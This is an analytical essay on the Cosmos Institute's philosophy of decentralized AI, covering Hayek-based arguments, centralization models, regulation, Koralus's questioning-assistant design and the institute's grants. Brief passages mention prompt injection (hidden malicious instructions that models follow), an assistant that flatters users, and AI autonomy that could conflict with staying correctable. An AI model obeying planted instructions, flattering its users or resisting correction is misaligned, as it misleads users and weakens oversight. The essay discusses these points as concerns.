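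He sets out the theory in the Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI*. It begins with two Greek words that Hayek used for order. *Taxis* is order that someone designs, like an army's chain of command. *Cosmos* is order that emerges from many independent actions, like a language or a market. McCord argues that decentralized systems handle knowledge better in four ways:

- They create it. People hold a race because nobody knows the winner beforehand, and in the same way competing firms find out what customers want and what it costs to provide.
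- They protect it. Authorities make mistakes, as doctors did when they rejected handwashing, and a system with many centers leaves room for someone to challenge them.
- They use it. Much valuable knowledge is tacit, such as a diplomat's ability to read a room, and its owners can act on it without explaining it. Prices then carry some of what they know to strangers.
- They institutionalize it. Markets and science give people feedback through profits or peer review, let them leave arrangements that fail, and rely on a few general rules.

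McCord concludes that central planning is "epistemologically impossible," even for an AI system. He thinks the Soviet Union would still have had bread lines if its planners had had supercomputers, because the knowledge they lacked existed only in scattered local practice.

This is a strong case against planning a whole economy, but the argument from experiment works only if mistakes stay limited. In the 2026 session McCord said that decentralization lets people try things, get them wrong and leave, "keeping mistakes from becoming total." A bad restaurant closes and its customers eat elsewhere. If one developer's mistake could kill people everywhere, nobody could leave or learn from it. McCord and the safety researchers disagree about whether AI can fail in that way, so Hayek's argument can't settle their dispute.

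### Can AI learn what the local manager knows?

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Zoë Hitzig of Harvard have recently challenged the claim about tacit knowledge, arguing that powerful AI will make central control more efficient. Their model, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), can describe a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. A manager who owns her café can fall back on it if talks with headquarters break down, so she has more reason to learn her neighborhood's tastes. Headquarters can make the cafés more valuable by coordinating them.

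If the managers' knowledge can't leave their heads, Hayek is right and local ownership produces more. Headquarters gains nothing from owning a café that it doesn't know how to run. But suppose AI can extract that knowledge from sales data, recordings and sensors. Central ownership is then sure to produce more whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that return she could get on her own. If she could get a fifth of it alone, coordination would have to raise the return by more than 60 percent.

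Headquarters might still receive more information than it can handle. With N cafés, of which it can process only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés, the same α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can handle five, coordination must multiply the return by about 2.5. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retail. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite and chose their stock centrally. The market share of the four largest American retailers has grown from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. But most of this happened before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not continue.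 They also expect some decisions to stay local, because data on rare cases is scarce, signals take time to travel, and people may insist on human judges and doctors.

They predict centralization but don't recommend it. They warn that concentrated economic power can become political power and weaken people's incentive to learn. McCord shares these fears, so if their prediction is right, his cause becomes more urgent, but his argument that decentralization works better becomes weaker.

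### Alex Chalmers's replies

In *AI won't fix central planning*, published by the Cosmos Institute in March 2026, Alex Chalmers argues against the idea that AI could make central planning work. He describes a bank manager who senses something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. An AI system could train on recordings of such meetings, but someone would first have to decide what to record, and that decision draws on the judgment the system is meant to replace. The manager also takes part in the conversation and will suffer if her judgment is wrong.

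Chalmers concedes that Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made tacit knowledge famous, thought driving could not be taught by formal instruction, and that cars now drive themselves. He replies that reading people is different in kind from steering. He may be right, but critics of AI have made similar claims about what machines can't do and had to revise them.

His better argument is that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, yet its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 and people discovered that they wanted one. Data on existing preferences could not have revealed this. But Morita was an executive overruling the rest of his company, so the example supports competition between firms but not local control inside them, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect to shrink. As a reader commented on the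 Cosmos Institute's blog, Chalmers gives good reasons to doubt that anyone will plan a whole economy, but an economy could become far more centralized and still have prices.

### Do these arguments apply to safety rules?

Acemoglu (2023) observes that Hayek's critique of planning has long supported objections to "all kinds of regulation." Extending the critique from planning to regulation requires more care than it usually gets. A planner has to know what millions of people want and how to produce it, while a regulator who requires companies to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon needs to know about only a few dangers and companies. Hayek accepted general restrictions on poisonous substances, and McCord's account of good institutions includes general rules and the courts that maintain them.

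Part of the knowledge problem does apply to AI regulation. Regulators may not know which abilities are dangerous or where to set a threshold, and the companies they regulate understand the systems better. These are good reasons to keep rules simple and revise them often, but not to reject rules altogether. Scott Alexander makes a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, a reply to the economist Glen Weyl's charge that rationalists ignore local knowledge. He complains that critics of top-down policy always cite the same few disasters, and offers mandatory vaccination as another case to study.

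Chalmers reached a similar position in a second essay, the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* (2026). He argues that "governance must go where the knowledge is," so oncologists, for example, would set the norms for AI in cancer medicine. He takes the idea from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation. Near Valencia, farmers' associations divide the water within each canal, and a tribunal above them settles disputes between communities. Chalmers wants a comparable structure for AI, in which medical boards refuse to certify unsafe tools and insurers charge doctors more if they misuse them.

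But he makes an exception for protecting the weights of the most advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained system) and for thresholds on dangerous capabilities. He writes that these need "a degree of either state or interstate coordination." Both are among the top priorities of people worried about catastrophe, so the institute's own writer accepts much of what they ask for on this point.

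Chalmers still opposes a single framework for controlling the AI companies and cites Ostrom's work on climate change, in which she favored letting cities, regions and countries cut emissions in parallel. The comparison is imperfect because each city's cuts help a little whatever other cities do, whereas one careless AI developer could undo the caution of all the rest.

### Regulation, company power and open source

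McCord has been more hostile to regulation than Chalmers has. In the 2026 session, a reader asked about a left-right coalition for sensible rules. McCord welcomed the coalition but not the rules, and called the European Union's AI Act "a classic example of doctor-induced illness." He said the act created a "compliance moat" that only the largest companies can cross and did almost nothing about the risks. He gave no evidence for either claim, and the act's main requirements for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect. He would rather change what people build, fund and teach. He also opposes a single global regime for AI because it would impose one model on every society.

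His fear of concentrated power extends to companies. He said in the same session that "we should be wary of a small number of actors" building their own view of human nature into systems that everyone uses. In the *Reason* essay *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?*, McCord called for transparency and competition. He hasn't explained who would force a powerful company to open its systems to challenge. Chalmers does admit the difficulty, writing that checks by professional bodies and insurers can't undo the concentration of advanced AI in a few companies. A reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog added that computing power, model weights and cloud access are beyond the reach of most such bodies.

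McCord said he would take it seriously if someone showed him that decentralization produced worse results in a domain he cared about. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse are an obvious candidate for such a domain.

Open-source AI, which anyone can inspect and modify, is one possible answer to concentrated power. McCord has launched open-source AI projects, and he announced that the Oxford lab would turn philosophical principles into open-source software. Chalmers lists open-source communities among the bodies that could govern how people use AI. Neither position settles whether companies should publish the weights of their most capable models. Publication would spread power more widely than any rule McCord criticizes, but nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, people could not simply abandon the experiment, as McCord's case for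 decentralization assumes they can.

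## How does the Cosmos Institute try to turn its philosophy into technology?

The institute calls its method "philosophy-to-code," meaning the translation of ideas about human flourishing into working software. In its founding announcement, the Cosmos Institute compared this to the way the American founders turned philosophical principles into law. Harry Law, a researcher there, fills in the comparison in Form Ventures' *Why "philosopher builders" are crucial in the AI era*. Locke, Montesquieu and Smith wrote about natural rights, the separation of powers and free markets, and Law says their ideas reached constitutions and legal codes within a generation or two. (In Locke's case it took about a century.)

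The comparison leaves out how the founders' principles became binding. State conventions debated and ratified the Constitution, elected legislatures can amend it, and courts enforce it. Software takes effect when somebody releases it. Law cites Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method of training models to follow written principles, as one example of philosophy-to-code, but Anthropic chooses the principles and can change them without a vote.

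HAI Lab offers two closer precedents. Bertrand Russell's work on mathematical knowledge led eventually to Alan Turing's definition of a universal computer, and Michael Bratman's philosophy of practical reason influenced the design of software agents. These cases show that philosophy can shape technology, but Russell wasn't trying to invent a computer, so his case is weak evidence that an institution can produce such results on purpose.

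### Philosopher-builders and the Oxford lab

The institute wants philosopher-builders to do this work. Its essay *The Philosopher-Builder* argues that a builder's first duty is to decide what to build for, and that builders who don't consider this still choose a purpose by default. For instance, a company that trains its AI on whichever replies people prefer has assumed that what people want at the moment is good for them. The essay's hero is Benjamin Franklin, who started a subscription library to break the hold of clergy and aristocrats on learning, and financed printers across the colonies so that no single authority could silence dissent.

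The essay also argues that this approach can be profitable. Substack lets writers own their subscriber lists and leave the platform, and traders buy Bloomberg terminals because they want to make better decisions. These companies show that a product can respect its users and make money, but not that philosophy caused their success. Companies that compete for people's attention also make a great deal of money.

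HAI Lab opened in late 2024 inside Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. According to the University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, Cosmos gave it founding support, and Koralus, who studies human reasoning, became the first McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI. One of the lab's researchers, Joel Lehman, had worked at OpenAI and wanted to study how machines could help people cultivate virtue. McCord told Green that nobody could really justify that project under an AI company's business model. The lab also runs a yearly seminar for about equal numbers of computer science and philosophy students. They might read Mill on how people correct collective errors and then hear from a researcher at the image-generation company Midjourney. At the end of the seminar, they apply for money to build something.

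### Koralus's dilemma

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) sets out the most complete design to come from the people around Cosmos. Koralus is a senior research fellow at the institute and takes the phrase "autocomplete for life" from McCord, so his paper develops McCord's argument rather than independently confirming it.

The paper begins with a dilemma. People who refuse AI's help may lose agency, because modern life presents more choices than they can handle and they must compete with people who accept it. But those who accept it may lose autonomy, because systems that frame and recommend options gradually set their priorities for them. In his speech at the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI* (2026), Koralus added that people gain more the earlier they bring AI into their reasoning. Giving a system a broad goal often works better than managing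 its every step, but it also means handing over more judgment.

One possible solution is to let AI steer people gently toward what is good for them. Koralus tests this idea by looking at nudges, which change what people tend to choose without taking any option away. For example, an employer might enroll all its staff in a retirement plan and let them opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading advocate of nudging, argues that nudges are inevitable because people always choose within some frame. Koralus replies that a choice can have a frame that nobody designed, just as many old cities have a layout that nobody planned.

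Koralus also points out that strong framing effects are hard to find, and that some researchers see no evidence that nudging works once they correct for publication bias. This weakens Sunstein's claim, but also Koralus's own warning. Nudges that barely work are not much of a threat, so his case has to depend on what AI adds to them.

AI personalizes nudges. If one shopper sees a warning about sugar and another doesn't, they have no shared experience of the policy to discuss and will find it harder to object together. Sunstein says that officials owe citizens transparency, so personalized nudges fall short of his own standard. AI also extends nudging beyond government tools such as pension forms and soda labels, because an assistant could frame nearly every decision a person makes in a day.

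Koralus worries most about learning. Every nudge relies on a model of how the world works, and that model can go out of date. When employers guaranteed pensions, workers could sensibly take what they were given. When that system changed, people with little practice in financial planning suddenly had to do it. If everyone makes decisions through software with a fixed model, fewer people will notice when the model no longer fits. This argument applies Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge to ordinary life, and it is the strongest part of the paper because it holds even if the nudges' designers mean well.

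### Judgments that would survive questioning

Koralus finds his alternative in philosophical conversation. Suppose someone believes knowledge is justified true belief. A friend asks about a man who looks at his watch at noon, sees that it shows noon, and doesn't know the watch is broken. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but most people conclude that he doesn't know the time. Anyone who gives up the definition after hearing this has changed their own mind, even though a friend asked the question. Koralus thinks AI could ask questions that work the same way.

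Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium," from the Greek word for questioning. Roughly, a person's judgment is in equilibrium relative to a set of questions if they would still hold it, by their own standards, after considering any question in the set. They need not have considered any of the questions yet. Koralus asks only that people respond to questions that come up, since someone who looked for every possible doubt would never decide anything.

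His main example is a hurried person ordering dinner from a delivery app. This person would normally pick fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and would make the same choice after thinking about nutrition and delivery times. Then the app displays a large sign showing what is most popular in the area, and the person worries about missing out and orders that instead. The app has removed no options and the sign may be accurate, but the person wouldn't make this new choice after thinking it over, because popularity isn't what they care about.

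The example shows how a true and harmless-looking message can interfere with someone's judgment. But the same sign could help a visitor who doesn't know any of the restaurants and would, on reflection, want to follow the crowd. So a designer can't tell from the sign alone whether it undermines autonomy.

Equilibrium also protects less than McCord wants, because a person can be in equilibrium without exercising any judgment. Bi's friend might accept every item on his ChatGPT schedule if he reflected on it, but never actually reflect on it. Koralus even wants the system to minimize mental effort, so that people can reach sound judgments quickly on more subjects. That helps agency, but it could leave people with as little practice in deciding as an ordinary chatbot does.

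### What the assistant would need

Koralus compares his ideal assistant to a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions but lets them reach their own answers. To do this on every subject, the assistant would need many "inquiry complexes," structured sets of questions that communities of truth-seekers have learned to ask. It would draw on the sets each user cares about and help the user reach equilibrium. Koralus adds several safeguards and design features:

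- privacy strict enough to protect freedom of thought, so that people don't censor themselves while deliberating;
- security against attackers who slip in hidden instructions or impersonate a trusted source;
- user ownership, so that no company or government can change the assistant without permission or cut it off;
- learning from users and other AI systems, when the users allow it;
- a marketplace where assistants and question sets compete;
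- a modular design, so that people can add better technology without giving up control of the core.

The paper reports no working system or experiment. As an early sign that the goal is realistic, Koralus cites a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But the researchers had instructed the AI to argue against the belief, and Koralus's tutor isn't supposed to push students toward a conclusion.

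Some parts are already practical. According to the Cosmos Institute's *New Decentralized AI Project and Philosophy x Entrepreneurship Series* (2025), HAI Lab set up its own machines in September 2025 to run a full-size DeepSeek model, whose weights anyone can download. Few people could afford to do this at home, but a university or hospital could.

Giving the assistant the right motives is harder. Koralus says a manipulator can ask the same questions as a philosopher but with a different aim, and that an assistant must seek the truth itself to help others seek it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) states that AI agents "are not at present explicitly truth-seeking" because they don't independently question their own beliefs or look for evidence against them. It also says they generally can't correct their own errors without outside feedback, but it cites a 2023 paper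 for this, which is old for such a fast-moving field.

In the 2026 speech, Koralus went further and asked whether AI needs considerable autonomy of its own to protect ours. That autonomy would be hard to combine with user ownership. An assistant needs some independence to challenge its owner, but the more it has, the less the owner controls it. Such autonomy would also be hard to reconcile with McCord's demand that powerful systems remain correctable.

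### Who picks the questions, and who wants them?

Koralus admits that nobody can fully settle which questions are relevant, because the boundaries are open to question too, so he relies on practice. For example, scientists don't have to rule out an evil demon before they trust an experiment, and friends enjoying dinner don't have to ask whether there's a better dinner elsewhere.

A harder case than these is someone deciding whether to leave a religious community. Its elders would ask different questions from people who had already left, and a judgment that held up under the first set might not hold up under the second. Koralus lets users choose which communities to join, so they could choose ones that never ask anything uncomfortable. If an authority screened the question sets to prevent this, it would have much of the central power he wants to avoid. He also grants that a tutor's own views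 affect which questions come up, so an assistant could influence its user without stating an opinion. Competition between question sets might expose the worst of them, but only if users want to be challenged.

McCord has given a good reason to doubt that people want an assistant that questions them. He told Green that thinking is hard and that teenagers facing complicated social situations "want this oracle to tell you." A marketplace might then reward the assistant that flatters best. The Turkish mathematics experiment can't show whether students would choose a tutor that holds back answers, because the researchers assigned them to it. But people pay for language lessons and for apps that block their own phones, so there is some demand for useful difficulty. Koralus's assistant also wouldn't question people about everything. It would probably do best in schools and clinics, where someone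 other than the user chooses the software, but the school or clinic would then also choose the questions.

### Fellowships and small grants

The institute's fellowships last up to a year, with possible extensions, and pay at a rate of $75,000 a year, according to its *Research & Fellowships*. They also cover travel and can include computing power. The current fellow, Tianyi Alex Qiu, who previously worked at Anthropic, is building tools that help AI models find contradictions in their own reasoning so that the models can help users do the same. Koralus's assistant would need something similar.

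The grants are much smaller, usually $1,000 to $10,000, and recipients have 90 days to build a prototype. Applicants need no credentials and hear back in about four weeks, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants are back!*. The program is modeled on Emergent Ventures, the quick-decision grant program that Tyler Cowen runs. In 2026 the institute announced 80 projects, its largest group so far. At the usual grant sizes, the group would cost $80,000 to $800,000 in total, enough to try many ideas but not to run a study that follows people for years.

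### Mill and the free-speech grants

The institute offers one set of grants in partnership with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organization. In May 2025, FIRE (2025) announced a joint pool of $1 million in cash and computing credits for open-source projects that help people find and debate ideas.

The case for the program comes from the second chapter of *On Liberty*, where Mill argues that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be wrong. The opinion may be true, or partly true. Even if it is false, people who never have to defend the truth against it will come to hold the truth as "dead dogma." In their *Reason* essay, McCord, Koralus, and FIRE's president, Greg Lukianoff, condense this into "Mill's Trident": admitting that people make mistakes, welcoming opposing views, and continuing to question what everyone accepts.

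The essay warns that AI could become a "shadow censor" that hides ideas through ranking rules and caution about liability, without anyone banning them. In its example, a child's asthma might improve with an off-label treatment that thousands have used successfully, while an AI search shows only approved treatments. A parent would want to know about the off-label one. But a remedy that doesn't work can also have thousands of satisfied users, and an AI system has to list something first. Mill gives strong reasons not to suppress the treatment, but he doesn't say how prominently to display it or with what warning.

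The essay also proposes a tamper-proof logbook that would put every answer an AI model gives on a public ledger. Taken literally, this conflicts with the privacy Koralus demands in his own paper, since answers often reveal what the user asked. A ledger that recorded only replies to standard test questions would avoid the problem.

### What the grants have produced

The FIRE track of the 2026 group includes a project much like the logbook, Jordi Calvet-Bademunt's Free Speech Ledger, which will keep a signed record of how AI models treat lawful but contested speech. The record could show that a company had quietly changed a model's behavior, but not whether the change made the model's answers more accurate.

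The Cosmos Institute also announced several projects that put Koralus's ideas into practice. Sarah Meiklejohn's PAUSE is a chatbot that resists giving final verdicts on difficult questions. Alicia Guo's Shared Commonplace sends a person's question to friends and saved notes instead of answering it. This is closer than a private tutor to Tocqueville's idea of people learning freedom together. Nayel Kaddar, who attended the Oxford seminar, borrowed Koralus's title for The Philosophic Turn in Clinical AI, a prototype that uses Socratic questions to bring patients' values into medical decisions. Medicine should be a good test, because researchers can later ask patients whether they understood their choice and still agree with it. The announcement described plans and reported no results.

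The Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* lists results from earlier grants. One project, Priori, shows the hidden choices behind an AI answer, such as its tone and assumed values, and lets users adjust them. Its creator, now a Cosmos fellow, is studying how it affects autonomy. Cheng-Wei Hu built Thought Refractor, which turns text into charts and concept maps, and used its approach in a startup called Wondering. The institute reports that Wondering's app reached second place on Product Hunt, a site where people vote for new products. The ranking suggests interest in the app but doesn't show that using it improves anyone's thinking.

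Acceptance at a scientific conference is better evidence, since reviewers outside the institute make the decision. Two of the projects that led to accepted papers have little to do with autonomy. TLM-1, a language model that learns when a document was written and can trace how words change meaning, led to a paper at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Another grantee's paper, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, explains why models follow malicious instructions hidden in text. MoSaIC, which also led to conference papers, is closer to the institute's aims because it studies how people learn from one another in ways that solitary AI tutoring can miss. None of this shows that a Cosmos-funded tool has made anyone more self-directed. What the grants themselves achieved is also hard to tell, because the institute picks talented people and then highlights the ones who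 do well.

### Inside the labs and outside them

In 2026 the institute named eight senior research fellows, five of whom work at AI companies. Its *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group* lists Séb Krier and Julia Haas of Google DeepMind, Houda Nait El Barj of OpenAI, Matthew Botvinick of Anthropic and Ben Bariach of Microsoft. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was already a founding fellow.

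These ties could help the institute influence systems that far more people use than will try a 90-day prototype. If a fellow persuaded one large company to make its chatbot ask better questions, that could matter more than all the grants together. The fellows also know which proposals are technically realistic.

However, the institute warns about the power of a few large AI companies and praises HAI Lab for working outside their business models. A fellow who works for one of those companies may hesitate to criticize it in public, and the institute may hesitate to embarrass its own fellows. Nothing in the record shows this has happened, and the institute says it is funded by philanthropic donations. Still, the fellows are better placed to improve how a model talks to people than to win the user ownership Koralus wants, which would make it easier for customers to leave these companies. The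 institute needs independent researchers for that work. Andrew Hall of Stanford, one of the three academics in the group, built a test of how models respond to authoritarian requests. The institute says Anthropic has cited the test in evaluating its most advanced models, which suggests that outsiders can influence a lab without joining it.

The institute also has a for-profit affiliate, Cosmos Holdings, which starts companies and invests in others. In *Introducing Cosmos*, Bi presents the two as parts of one effort, with the nonprofit handling education, fellowships and grants. Investment could fund much more work on a good prototype than a $10,000 grant can. It also gives people in the institute's circle a financial reason to prefer ideas that will sell, and an assistant that questions its users may be harder to sell than one that just gives them answers. Bi doesn't explain how the two organizations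 would handle a grantee who wants investment.
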